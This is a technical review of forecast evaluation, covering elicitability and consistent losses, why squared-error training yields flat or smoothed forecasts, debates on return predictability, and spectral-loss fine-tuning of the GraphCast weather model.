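$$\mathbb{E}_F\bigl[\ell(Y,T(F))\bigr]\le\mathbb{E}_F\bigl[\ell(Y,z)\bigr].$$

The loss is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well. Without strictness the property can be worthless: a loss that charges 1 for every forecast is consistent for every summary. Statisticians call a summary elicitable if it has at least one strictly consistent loss. (Proper scoring rules apply the same idea to forecasts of whole distributions.)

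Most elicitable summaries have many such losses. Under mild smoothness conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

$$\ell(y,z)=\phi(y)-\phi(z)-\phi'(z)(y-z),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function. Taking $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error. For positive quantities, $\phi(y)=-\ln y$ gives $y/z-\ln(y/z)-1$, which econometricians use for forecasts of volatility under the name QLIKE. Both losses reward the forecast 4.9 for the shop.

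Losses that are consistent for the same target can still rank forecasts differently when the forecasts miss it. Under squared error, a forecast of 2 is better than one of 10, with an expected loss of 25.9 against 43.5. Under QLIKE, the forecast of 10 is better, with 0.66 against 1.01, because this loss penalises very low forecasts heavily. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2017) shows that if two forecasts lie on the same side of the target, the nearer one has the lower expected loss under any strictly consistent loss, given weak conditions on the summary. Here 2 and 10 lie on opposite sides of the target, 4.9, so their order depends on the loss. Real models are never exact, so this affects most practical comparisons. A designer who knows the consequences of errors should use a loss that reflects them, and one who doesn't can compare the models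 under a range of consistent losses.

The choice of summary also determines whether forecasts add up. Retailers often want forecasts for single products to sum to the forecast for the whole store. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, a 2022 commentary, considers two products whose demands are independent and follow the same skewed distribution. The best forecasts for each product are 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error and 0.693 under percentage error. For the two together they are 4, 3.672 and 2.674. Only under squared error is the combined forecast twice the forecast for one product, and under percentage error it is nearly four times as large. A retailer that requires forecasts to add up and also judges them by percentage error therefore has conflicting requirements.

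### Summaries that no loss can elicit

Some summaries have no strictly consistent loss. The usual proof uses mixtures. Suppose a summary has the same value $t$ for two distributions, and some loss is strictly consistent for it. Then $t$ is the forecast with the lowest expected loss under each distribution. If a coin toss decides which distribution applies, the expected loss of any forecast is the average of its two expected losses, so $t$ is still best. A summary that has a strictly consistent loss, called elicitable, must therefore equal $t$ for the mixture too.

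The variance fails this test. Demand that is certain to be 0 has zero variance, and so does demand that is certain to be 10, but an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 25. No loss can therefore reward a forecaster for reporting the variance alone.

Expected shortfall, the tail average from the first section, fails too. For example, the average of the highest half of outcomes is 2 when demand is certain to be 2. It is also 2 when demand is 4 with probability one quarter and 0 otherwise, because the highest half then contains as many zeros as fours. For an equal mixture of these two cases, it is 2.5. A designer can still minimise the tail average of a model's losses, as the first section described, but no loss for single outcomes has the tail average of the outcomes themselves as its best forecast.

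The most likely value, or mode, is harder to elicit. Zero-one loss elicits it for counts such as the shop's demand. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the chance of an exactly correct forecast is zero, so every forecast has the same expected loss. Counting near misses as correct changes the target to the middle of the most likely interval of a given width. If the shop counts any forecast within 1 unit as correct, its best forecast changes from 10, which is right 40% of the time, to anything from 1 to 2, which is right 60% of the time.

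*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) proves that no other loss solves the problem, even for smooth distributions with a single peak. The proof considers distributions that are almost flat over an interval, with a slight peak at one point or another. Moving the peak changes the mode by a large amount but hardly changes any expected loss. In the limit, all forecasts in the interval have the same expected loss. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that, for smooth single-peaked distributions, a forecaster also cannot calculate the mode from any finite set of other summaries of a standard kind.

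The variance and expected shortfall can be rescued by asking for a second number as well. For a reported mean $m$ and variance $v$, consider the loss

$$\ell(y,(m,v))=\ln v+\frac{(y-m)^2}{v}.$$

Its expected value is $\ln v+\bigl(\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(\mu-m)^2\bigr)/v$, which is lowest when $m$ is the true mean and $v$ the true variance. The shop's best report is therefore a mean of 4.9 and a variance of 17.49. The formula comes from the normal distribution, but the result holds for data that are not normal. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives a version for several quantities at once, with covariances.

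The method works because the mean minimises the expected squared error, and the variance is that minimum. Expected shortfall is similarly related to the quantile at which the tail begins. In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) gave the first general proof that this quantile and the expected shortfall are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions.

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out a limit of this repair, which is that it can only compare pairs of mean and variance. If the shop's forecaster wrongly reports a mean of 2, the best variance to report with it is 25.9, because $v$ must also include the error in the mean. A good score for the pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the variance is right, and the method can't rank two forecasters who supply only variances.

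### Gneiting's simulation and his rule

The simulation with a statistician, an optimist and a pessimist shows what happens when forecasters do not know how they will be judged. The daily asset value in Gneiting's design is $Y_t=Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes from day to day. Each day's variance is three quarters of the previous day's variance, plus a fifth of the previous day's asset value, plus a constant 0.05. Large moves therefore tend to follow large moves. The statistician forecasts $\sigma_t^2$. The asset value averages 1 in the long run, well below the optimist's constant forecast of 5 and well above the pessimist's of 0.05.

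Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster, Mr Bayes, who has the same information as the statistician but is also told the loss in advance. He reports $\sigma_t^2$ for squared error, the median, $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, for absolute error, and $2.366\,\sigma_t^2$ for relative error, which divides by the forecast. For percentage error he reports $10^{-10}$, because in this simulation a smaller positive forecast always has a lower expected loss. In the table of average scores, a percentage error of 1.00 means 100%.

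| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician knows the process perfectly but still loses to a constant forecast on three of the four measures. Mr Bayes differs from the statistician only in knowing which summary to report, and no one beats him on any of the four.

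This is why Gneiting says forecasters should know the loss or the target summary in advance. If the request names a summary, that summary must be elicitable, and the loss used to judge the forecasts must be consistent for it. A competition that uses losses with different targets should let entrants submit a different forecast for each. Fissler and Ziegel add that fixing the loss before anyone sees the data prevents people from manipulating the ranking afterwards.

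The rule matters in practice because percentage error is common. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it and 6% to 10% used squared error. He also notes that the US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error, and he calls minimising both at once "an impossible task".

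### Training on one loss and ranking on another

The same problem arises when a team trains a model on one loss and a benchmark ranks it on another. Suppose a partly trained model of the shop's demand forecasts 2. As training with squared error continues, the forecast approaches 4.9 and the squared error falls from 25.9 to 17.5, but the absolute error rises from 3.50 to 4.08. On a benchmark that uses absolute error, the fully trained model would rank below both its earlier version and a constant forecast of 1. An engineer who saw only the ranking might blame overfitting, or try a larger network, which would get even closer to 4.9.

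Matching the loss to the requested summary removes this error. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) describes a synthetic experiment on forecasts of the time until an event. Some pairings of a summary with an inconsistent loss ranked the forecasters in the wrong order. Scoring their medians by absolute error ranked them correctly, although the difference between one pair of forecasters was not statistically significant.

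Changing the measure used to rank models does not change what they have learned. *Beyond Model Ranking* (2026) trained models for industrial series on different losses and scored them all by squared error, absolute error and quantile loss. Models trained on squared error degraded most on series with many zeros, and those trained on absolute error degraded most on strongly skewed series. This pattern held under all three measures, so it came from the training loss.

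On ordinary data the choice of measure often matters less. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022), a large empirical study, found that average rankings differed only slightly between error measures. In *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 232,200 test instances, squared and absolute error give closely correlated rankings of the models and put the same model first. One likely reason is that the mean and the median are close when a distribution is nearly symmetric, so the two losses reward almost the same forecast.

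These findings are good evidence about averages over many series, but weaker about any particular one. In QuitoBench, the model with the lowest squared error also had the lowest absolute error in only 54.4% of instances. A company that forecasts one skewed series cannot rely on agreement across thousands of others. Agreement between the two measures also does not help a user who needs a 90th percentile, since neither rewards it.

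If the model outputs a predictive distribution, the designer can often correct such a mismatch without retraining by reporting the summary that the specification names. Ebrahim and colleagues, for example, replaced the median of TimesFM-3 with the average of its quantiles. A model that outputs only a point forecast cannot be corrected this way, because distributions with the same mean can have different medians. A mean of 4.9 could come from the shop's distribution, whose median is 2, or from a symmetric one, whose median is also 4.9.

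## Why squared error produces flat and smoothed forecasts

The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the conditional mean, which averages all the futures that could follow the observed past. Where one possible future rises and another falls, the movements partly cancel, so the average of many jagged paths is a smooth curve that varies less than they do. Far enough ahead, the curve often flattens out at the long-run average of the series.

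### How much of the spread the mean leaves out

Let $Y$ be the value $h$ steps ahead, $X$ the observed past and $m(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ the conditional mean. The outcome is this mean plus a surprise, $Y=m(X)+\varepsilon$. The surprise averages zero whatever the past was, so it is uncorrelated with $m(X)$, and the two variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\bigl(m(X)\bigr)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr].$$

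This is the law of total variance. The term $\mathrm{Var}(m(X))$ is the variance of the best forecast under squared error. It is smaller than the variance of the outcomes unless the past determines the future exactly.

The conditional uncertainty gap, which Green and colleagues introduced, is the share of the variance that the past cannot explain:

$$G=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

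The best forecast therefore has a squared error of $G\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ and an amplitude ratio (the standard deviation of the forecasts divided by that of the outcomes) of $\sqrt{1-G}$. The ratio is 0.71 if the past explains half of the variance, 0.32 if it explains 10%, and 0.10 if it explains 1%. For the series that moves by +1 or −1 at random, $G$ is 1 and the best forecast does not vary.

Like the noise floor, the gap depends on the horizon and on what the forecaster knows, so at a given horizon only new information can reduce it.

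### An autoregressive series ten steps ahead

In a simple autoregressive series, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The noise is normal with mean zero and variance 0.19, which keeps the variance of the series at 1. After ten steps, only $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$ of the current value remains, so the mean forecast is $0.35\,x_t$. Its amplitude ratio is 0.35 and its squared error is $1-0.35^2=0.88$. The gap is also 0.88, because the variance is 1.

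If the current value is 2, the mean forecast falls smoothly to 1.8, then 1.62, and reaches 0.70 at the tenth step. The real series receives a shock with a standard deviation of 0.44 at every step, and none of that movement appears in the forecast.

A forecaster who wants the full spread could repeat the last value. This forecast has an amplitude ratio of 1, because $x_t$ varies as much as $x_{t+10}$, but its squared error is $1+1-2\times0.35=1.30$. The forecaster could also draw a value at random from the true predictive distribution. The draw also has a ratio of 1, but its squared error is 1.76, because the outcome and the draw each have a variance of 0.88 around the predictive mean.

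| Steps ahead | Amplitude ratio of the mean forecast | Squared error: mean forecast | Squared error: last value | Squared error: random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.76 | 1.97 |

One step ahead, repeating the last value restores the full spread and adds almost no squared error. Ten steps ahead, it has a higher squared error than a constant forecast of zero, whose squared error is 1 at every horizon. A competition scored on squared error at ten steps would therefore rank both full-spread forecasts below a constant.

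A forecast with an amplitude ratio of 1 can still look unlike a real path. Repeating the last value ten times gives a flat line, and the ratio is 1 only because the line's height changes from one forecast to the next. Drawing a whole ten-step path at random would give both a ratio of 1 and realistic movement from step to step.

### The accuracy–realism theorem

Green and colleagues prove that no point forecast can both minimise squared error and match the distribution of outcomes. Their theorem covers forecasts that always give the same output for the same past, and it holds whenever $Y$ has a finite, non-zero variance and the gap is above zero.

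The excess risk of a forecast $f$ is $\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-m(X))^2]$, so only the conditional mean $m(X)$ minimises squared error. By the law of total variance, the conditional mean has a variance of $(1-G)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, which is less than $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ when $G$ is above zero. In that case, any forecast with the same variance as the outcomes has a higher squared error than the conditional mean. This includes every forecast with the same distribution as the outcomes. The result holds for any type of model and any training method.

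The minimum cost of restoring the spread follows from the fact that a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. For a forecast with the same standard deviation as the outcomes,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-m(X))^2\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathrm{Var}(Y)\,\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-G}\bigr)^2 .$$

In the autoregressive example, the right-hand side is $0.65^2=0.42$. Adding the unavoidable error of 0.88 gives 1.30, the lowest error possible for a forecast with the full spread. Repeating the last value gives exactly this error.

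Random variation around the mean $m(X)$ raises a forecast's expected squared error. Given the past, the expected squared error of a random forecast is the variance of the outcome plus the forecast's mean squared distance from $m(X)$. A draw from the true predictive distribution has exactly twice the lowest attainable expected error.

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve between the two extremes. They measured realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance $P$, which for single values is the root mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes after sorting each by size. If the conditional mean has squared error $D^*$ and distance $P^*$, the lowest error attainable at a smaller distance $P$ is

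$$D(P)=D^*+(P^*-P)^2 .$$

The formula holds for any distribution with a finite variance. Because the added error grows with the square of the spread restored, the first increases in spread add little error. In the autoregressive example, accepting 5% more squared error raises the best attainable amplitude ratio from 0.35 to 0.56. Averaging the mean forecast and the last value gives $0.67\,x_t$, which closes half of the shortfall in spread and adds a quarter of the error that closing all of it would add. Its error is 0.98, still slightly below that of a constant forecast.

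Freirich and colleagues also conclude that random draws are often a wasteful way to get realistic outputs, as the difference between 1.76 and 1.30 illustrates. But many draws from the same past show the range of values that could follow it, whereas the last value gives no indication of uncertainty.

In image restoration, the same averaging produces blur. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proved that when the original image cannot be recovered with certainty, no measure of the distance between the restored image and the original, squared error included, can guarantee realistic results. In the paper's experiment with noisy pictures of handwritten digits, the mean restoration was blurred. Choosing the most likely picture avoided the averaging, but more of the restored digits came out blank as the noise increased.

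### An experiment in which the gap is known

Nobody can observe the gap in real data, because each past is followed by only one future. Green and colleagues therefore simulated a series from the Mackey–Glass equation, a delayed-feedback model from physiology, with random noise added at each step. For each selected test window, they simulated 1,000 futures, which gave them close estimates of the conditional mean, the predictive distribution and the gap.

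The gap widened with the noise and the horizon. In one setting it was 0.05 at 20 steps, 0.57 at 100 and 0.87 at 200, so a perfect mean forecast would have amplitude ratios of about 0.97, 0.66 and 0.36. The researchers trained linear models, small neural networks and decision trees, then compared each model's squared error with the distance between the distributions of its forecasts and of the outcomes. At 20 steps the models clustered together, and a low error went with a realistic spread. At 200 steps there was a trade-off between the two, as the most accurate models made forecasts that varied too little and the realistic ones had larger errors.

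Green and colleagues compared two forecasts made without a trained model. One was the average of the simulated futures, and the other was a single future picked at random. The average fell at the accurate end of the frontier and the single future at the realistic end. Neither forecast contained any modelling error, so a fault in a network can't explain the difference.

### Direct, recursive and sampled forecasts

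How a multi-step forecast is produced affects where it falls on this frontier. A direct forecaster predicts all future steps at once, while a recursive one predicts a single step and feeds it back in to predict the next. If a model outputs a whole distribution, the user can report its mean or a random draw.

Green and colleagues compared these methods on nine real datasets covering electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates, as well as on the simulated series. For every series and every horizon up to 200 steps, they recorded which method had the lowest squared error and which came closest to the distribution of outcomes. The table gives each method's average share of wins on both measures.

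| Method | Lowest squared error | Closest to the distribution of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct point forecast | 60% | 6% |
| Recursive point forecast | 19% | 39% |
| Direct model of the distribution, mean | 19% | 2% |
| Direct model of the distribution, one draw | 0% | 49% |
| Recursive model of the distribution, mean | 1% | 0% |
| Recursive model of the distribution, one draw | 0% | 3% |

The two rows for the direct model of the distribution come from the same trained networks, but one reports the mean of the predicted distribution and the other reports a random draw from it. The mean was the most accurate forecast in 19% of cases and almost never the most realistic, while the draw was the most realistic in about half of the cases and never the most accurate.

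The result for recursive forecasts is harder to interpret. In the autoregressive example, a recursive forecaster with the correct coefficient multiplies $x_t$ by 0.9 ten times and gets $0.35\,x_t$, the same as a direct forecaster. Recursion can add spread only if the model is nonlinear or its coefficients are wrong, and nothing ensures that it adds the right amount in either case. The results also varied between datasets, with recursive point forecasts being the most realistic in 92% of cases for weather and 1% for electricity.

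The models in this comparison were small and untuned and received only the last 20 values, so a longer window would probably have narrowed the gap on some datasets. But the same pattern appeared with Chronos, a large pre-trained forecasting model from Amazon, which received 512 past values. Its single draws were more realistic than the averages of its draws, but the averages were more accurate.

### Amplitude and correlation

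A trained model may be flatter than the conditional mean, or vary more than it should. Wan and colleagues give an identity that helps to distinguish these cases. Take a forecast $f$ and an outcome $y$, both measured as deviations from their averages, and look for the multiplier $s$ that minimises the squared error of $s f$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(sf-y)^2\bigr]=s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)-2s\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)+\mathrm{Var}(y),$$

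which is lowest at $s^*=\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$. The amplitude ratio of the rescaled forecast is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{sd}(s^*f)}{\mathrm{sd}(y)}=\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(f,y)|}{\mathrm{sd}(f)\,\mathrm{sd}(y)}=|\mathrm{corr}(f,y)| .$$

When a forecast is scaled to minimise squared error, its amplitude ratio therefore equals its correlation with the outcomes. No forecast based on the available past can have a correlation above $\sqrt{1-G}$, so the gap also limits the amplitude of every forecast scaled this way. A weakly correlated forecast that varies as much as the outcomes is scaled too large to minimise squared error.

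The next table applies the identity to five forecasts of the autoregressive series, ten steps ahead.

| Forecast | Amplitude ratio | Correlation | Squared error | Squared error after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.35\,x_t$ (the mean) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| $0.20\,x_t$ | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| $x_t$ (the last value) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.88 |
| $0.35\,x_t$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
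| Random draw | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.76 | 0.99 |

If the ratio is below the correlation, as for $0.20\,x_t$, the forecast is flatter than squared error requires. If the ratio is above the correlation, shrinking the forecast would reduce the error. The last value contains the same information as the mean forecast, and rescaling recovers all of it. Noise partly obscures that information in the last two forecasts, so rescaling cannot reduce their errors to 0.88.

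A forecast with low amplitude can still be useful. Wan and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to predicting the direction correctly 51.6% of the time, if forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal. A trader could profit from that small advantage if trading costs were low enough. Multiplying the forecasts by 20 would make them vary more but would not improve the hit rate.

To see whether real models follow this pattern, Wan and colleagues ran Chronos and Google's TimesFM, without further training, on the 97 configurations of GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark. They estimated how predictable each configuration was from $R^2$, the share of its variance that a fixed set of simpler models explained. The amplitude ratio of the forecasts correlated with $\sqrt{R^2}$ at 0.88 for Chronos and 0.87 for TimesFM. Chronos and TimesFM each kept about three quarters of the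 real amplitude in the 65 configurations where the simpler models explained at least 30% of the variance, and under 6% of it in the six where the simpler models explained less than 5%.

Chronos trains on a loss that scores the whole predicted distribution rather than squared error. Its point forecasts still flatten because any sensible central value of a wide, symmetric distribution is close to the mean.

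The scan shows a strong association but does not test the ceiling. The simpler models may have missed some predictable structure, and the amplitudes were measured on the raw forecasts, not the rescaled ones. An amplitude ratio of 0.06 is about right for a forecast that explains about 0.4% of the variance. If more of the variance was predictable in those six configurations, the forecasts were flatter than they needed to be.

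### Whether the series or the question is at fault

Andreoletti argues that nothing is wrong with a flat forecast of a financial price. The standard idealisation is that prices are a martingale, so the conditional mean of every future price is the last observed price, and the conditional mean of every return is zero. Andreoletti adds that the argument still holds if prices are not an exact martingale, as long as any predictable part is small compared with the noise.

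In this view, a richer model can only add spurious movement. Andreoletti's proof uses a model so flexible that it reproduces its training data exactly. Given a new window, the model finds the most similar past window and forecasts whatever followed it. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ at each of $H$ future steps, this model's expected error is at least $2H\sigma^2$, because it copies old noise that is unrelated to the new noise. A linear model with one parameter has an error close to $H\sigma^2$. A random draw doubles the error for the same reason.

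Andreoletti tested this on the euro–dollar exchange rate, recorded every 30 seconds on about 1,160 afternoons from the end of 2020 to July 2025. PatchTST, a transformer forecaster, used 451 past values to predict the next 30. A simpler model multiplied the last price by a single fitted constant. Both were trained on 811 afternoons. On about 233 later afternoons, PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times that of the simpler model, and it did worse on 92% of them.

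This is good evidence that a flexible network can forecast worse than an almost flat line when data are scarce. The transformer's risk was well above the lowest attainable, so this is not an example of mismatch. The test also covers only one network and one currency pair. It measures errors but not amplitudes, so some of the excess error could come from a poor estimate of the price level rather than from spurious movement.

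Studies of shares support the claim that returns are nearly unpredictable. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) tests forecasts of the returns of five large US companies up to 20 trading days ahead. Pre-trained models had the lowest error in eight of ten tasks, but only two of the winning models, one on Amazon and one on Google, were significantly better than always forecasting zero. According to the paper, models in this field typically explain less than 1% of the variance of daily returns. At that level, a well-scaled forecast has an amplitude ratio below 0.1.

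A richer model does not necessarily produce a forecast that moves more. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast stock-market returns from as many as 12,000 random nonlinear features. Without any penalty on large coefficients, the error rose sharply as the number of features approached the number of training months, then fell again as they added more, so size alone did not determine the error. But none of these models beat the historical average return. Guo and colleagues also prove that if the features have no predictive power, the best penalty is infinite, which reduces even a rich model to a flat forecast of the historical average.

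Other researchers report that larger models do forecast returns better. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) describes theoretical work in which accuracy rises with complexity because very large models shrink their forecasts, which reduces variance. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) notes that critics attribute some of the reported gains to statistical artefacts. Guo and colleagues object similarly to the best-known positive result. They trace the model's success at timing the market to uncentred features, which made its forecasts follow the historical average, and find that this success disappears when the features are centred.

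Wan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Compression*, take the opposing view that the mean is the wrong target. They use a two-valued series like the ±1 example. A model that expects values very close to the average has the lowest possible squared error, yet it gives almost no probability to the only two values that occur. They propose judging models by how well they compress the data, which amounts to scoring the probability each model gave to what happened. Green and colleagues are more moderate, since their rule for choosing models keeps squared error as the main criterion.

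The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that the flat forecast minimises expected squared error on an unpredictable series, and that a better network will not change this. Andreoletti even concludes that progress in finance requires rethinking the objective, the prediction target or the decision problem, and suggests modelling the whole distribution. They still disagree about whether a particular flat forecast results from an unpredictable series, a poorly trained model or a badly chosen target, and the answer can differ from case to case.

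### Evidence for each view in a given case

There is a strong case for accepting a flat forecast if, on new data, its amplitude ratio is close to its correlation with the outcomes, and if using a longer window, additional inputs or a different model doesn't reduce the squared error. If even one other model clearly and repeatedly does better, the past contained information that the flat forecast missed. Failing to find such a model is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, since a richer model might still do better.

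Another useful check is to change the target and keep everything else the same. Wan and colleagues trained one small transformer on their hourly share data, once to forecast returns and once to forecast changes in trading volume. The amplitude ratio, measured across shares within each hour, was 0.03 for returns and 0.39 for volume. A fault in the code or the network would probably have flattened both forecasts, so the contrast suggests that returns are much less predictable than changes in volume.

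Unpredictability explained only part of the flatness. The return forecasts had an average correlation of 0.046 with the outcomes and an average amplitude ratio of 0.027, so multiplying them by about 1.7 would have given roughly the right scale. Training the same network to rank the shares raised the correlation to 0.124, so the model trained on squared error had also missed some of the available information.

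Evidence that the mean is the wrong target can come from other features of the predictive distribution, such as its variance. Financial returns have calm and turbulent periods, so past returns help predict the size of the next move even when they don't help predict its direction. In Gneiting's simulation, the best forecast of $Z_t$ under squared error is zero every day, which discards everything the forecaster knows about the changing variance of $Z_t$. A designer can test for this by using the log loss to compare a predictive distribution that changes with the past against a fixed one. If the changing distribution does better while no point forecast beats zero on squared error, the past contains useful information that the mean leaves out.

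The user's requirement can also settle the question without such a test, as it does for the engineer sizing a buffer for the ±1 series.

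## Smoothed weather maps: the best-documented case

Over the past few years, weather services and technology companies have trained neural networks on decades of past weather to make global forecasts. Most of the early models minimised squared error. Their average errors are low, but training on squared error makes their maps smoother the further ahead they forecast. The effect is easy to study because these maps can be compared directly with those from physics-based models, which keep much more of the detail.

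### The double penalty

Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 30 m/s in one of three neighbouring grid cells, each equally likely as far as the forecaster knows. The table gives the squared error of three forecasts, summed over the cells.

| Forecast for the three cells | Storm in the middle cell | Storm in an outer cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 30, 0 | 0 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
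| 10, 10, 10 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

A forecast that places the storm one cell away from its true position scores 1,800, twice the score of a forecast with no storm. The error adds 900 in the cell where the storm occurred and 900 in the cell where it was wrongly predicted. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The forecast with the lowest expected score is the mean, a weak disturbance with winds of 10 m/s in all three cells, which is not a possible outcome.

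Meteorologists knew of the double penalty long before they used neural networks. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* that for physics-based models it mainly makes evaluation harder, since a finer grid creates more chances to misplace a feature. But a network trained on squared error can reduce its penalty by weakening features whose position it cannot predict.

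### GraphCast's errors and its missing detail

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere at two successive times and predicts the state six hours later, which consists of about 86 million numbers. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own predictions as input. Its developers first trained it on single steps and then on sequences of up to 12 steps, or three days. The positions of small features become hard to predict over three days, so training on longer sequences favours weakening those features more strongly.

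*Learning to Advect* (Pereira, Gaudreault and colleagues, 2026) compares models on the 500 hPa geopotential, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5 km above the ground. For forecasts five days ahead in 2020, GraphCast's root mean squared error was 276 m²/s², lower than the 308 m²/s² of the physics-based high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

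Subich and colleagues compared GraphCast's forecasts with tropical cyclones from the summer of 2022 and found that its storms were too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in AI weather models generally.

To measure the missing detail, researchers treat a map as a sum of waves, from ones that span the globe to ones a few grid cells long. The power spectrum gives the variance that each wavelength contributes. Meteorologists label the waves by wavenumber $k$, roughly the number that fit around the Earth, so the wavelength is about $40{,}000/k$ km. A forecast's effective resolution is the shortest wavelength at which its variability is still realistic. This can be much coarser than the grid. GraphCast's grid points are at most 28 km apart, but Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts had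 lost a quarter of the real power at a wavelength of 1,250 km.

### A loss that separates amplitude from correlation

At each wavenumber, let $A$ be the amplitude of the forecast (the square root of its power) and $B$ that of the real weather. Let $c$ be their coherence, which is the correlation between the forecast waves and the real ones at that scale. The squared error of the map is the sum over all wavenumbers of

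$$A^2+B^2-2ABc .$$

This is lowest at $A=cB$. The best amplitude ratio therefore equals the correlation, as in the previous section, but now separately at each scale. Fine scales are harder to predict, so minimising squared error weakens them most.

Subich and colleagues checked this on a coarser version of GraphCast while it trained. For temperature waves about 400 km long, the amplitude ratio and the coherence stayed close almost from the start. The network first smoothed these waves, then partly sharpened them as it learned to predict them. This is good evidence that the smoothing comes from the loss.

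Their remedy begins by rewriting the squared error at each wavenumber as two terms:

$$(A-B)^2+2AB(1-c).$$

The first term is the error in amplitude. The second is the error from waves in the wrong place, but it also contains $A$, so a model can reduce it by weakening its waves. Subich and colleagues therefore replace $AB$ with the larger of $A^2$ and $B^2$:

$$(A-B)^2+2\max(A^2,B^2)(1-c).$$

If $A$ is below $B$, weakening the waves further increases the first term and no longer reduces the second. For a given coherence, the new loss is lowest at $A=B$. The table compares the two losses when the real amplitude is 1 and the coherence is 0.5.

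| Forecast amplitude | Squared error | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.75** | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | **1.00** |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

The two losses agree when the amplitude is right, and both are zero only for a perfect forecast. The adjusted loss has no cut-off or extra weight for the designer to choose. It has to treat each scale separately, because if it compared only the total variance of two maps, a model could make up for missing fine detail by exaggerating the large-scale waves.

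### The fine-tuning experiment

Subich and colleagues continued training the published GraphCast model with the adjusted loss, first on single steps and then on sequences of up to 12. This took about 26 days of computing on one graphics processor, whereas training a similar model from scratch takes about a year. They trained on weather from 2016 to 2021 and tested the resulting model on weather from 2022.

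The effective resolution improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, although the two figures use different criteria. The 1,250 km figure is the wavelength at which the original model had lost a quarter of the power. The new model smoothed only slightly, so the researchers instead used the wavelength below which its long forecasts had more power than the real weather. A version trained only on single steps had this excess below about 450 km, and its forecasts were less accurate.

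The new model's cyclones were about as strong as those in the ECMWF data used to train it, which are somewhat too weak. Its errors in cyclone position were the same as the original model's. For Hurricane Ian in September 2022, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it far too weak. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, so a model can predict its track well without resolving the storm.

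The original model's five-day forecasts of surface wind at North American weather stations were too weak at every percentile, especially in summer. After fine-tuning, their distribution matched that of the ECMWF data, which also understate strong winds. In winter, the 98th percentile was about 10 m/s in the ECMWF data and 11.5 m/s at the stations. Temperature extremes hardly changed, because local temperatures depend heavily on elevation, which the model receives as an input.

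More training alone did not restore the detail. Subich and colleagues repeated the same schedule with ordinary squared error and with absolute error, and both models remained too smooth.

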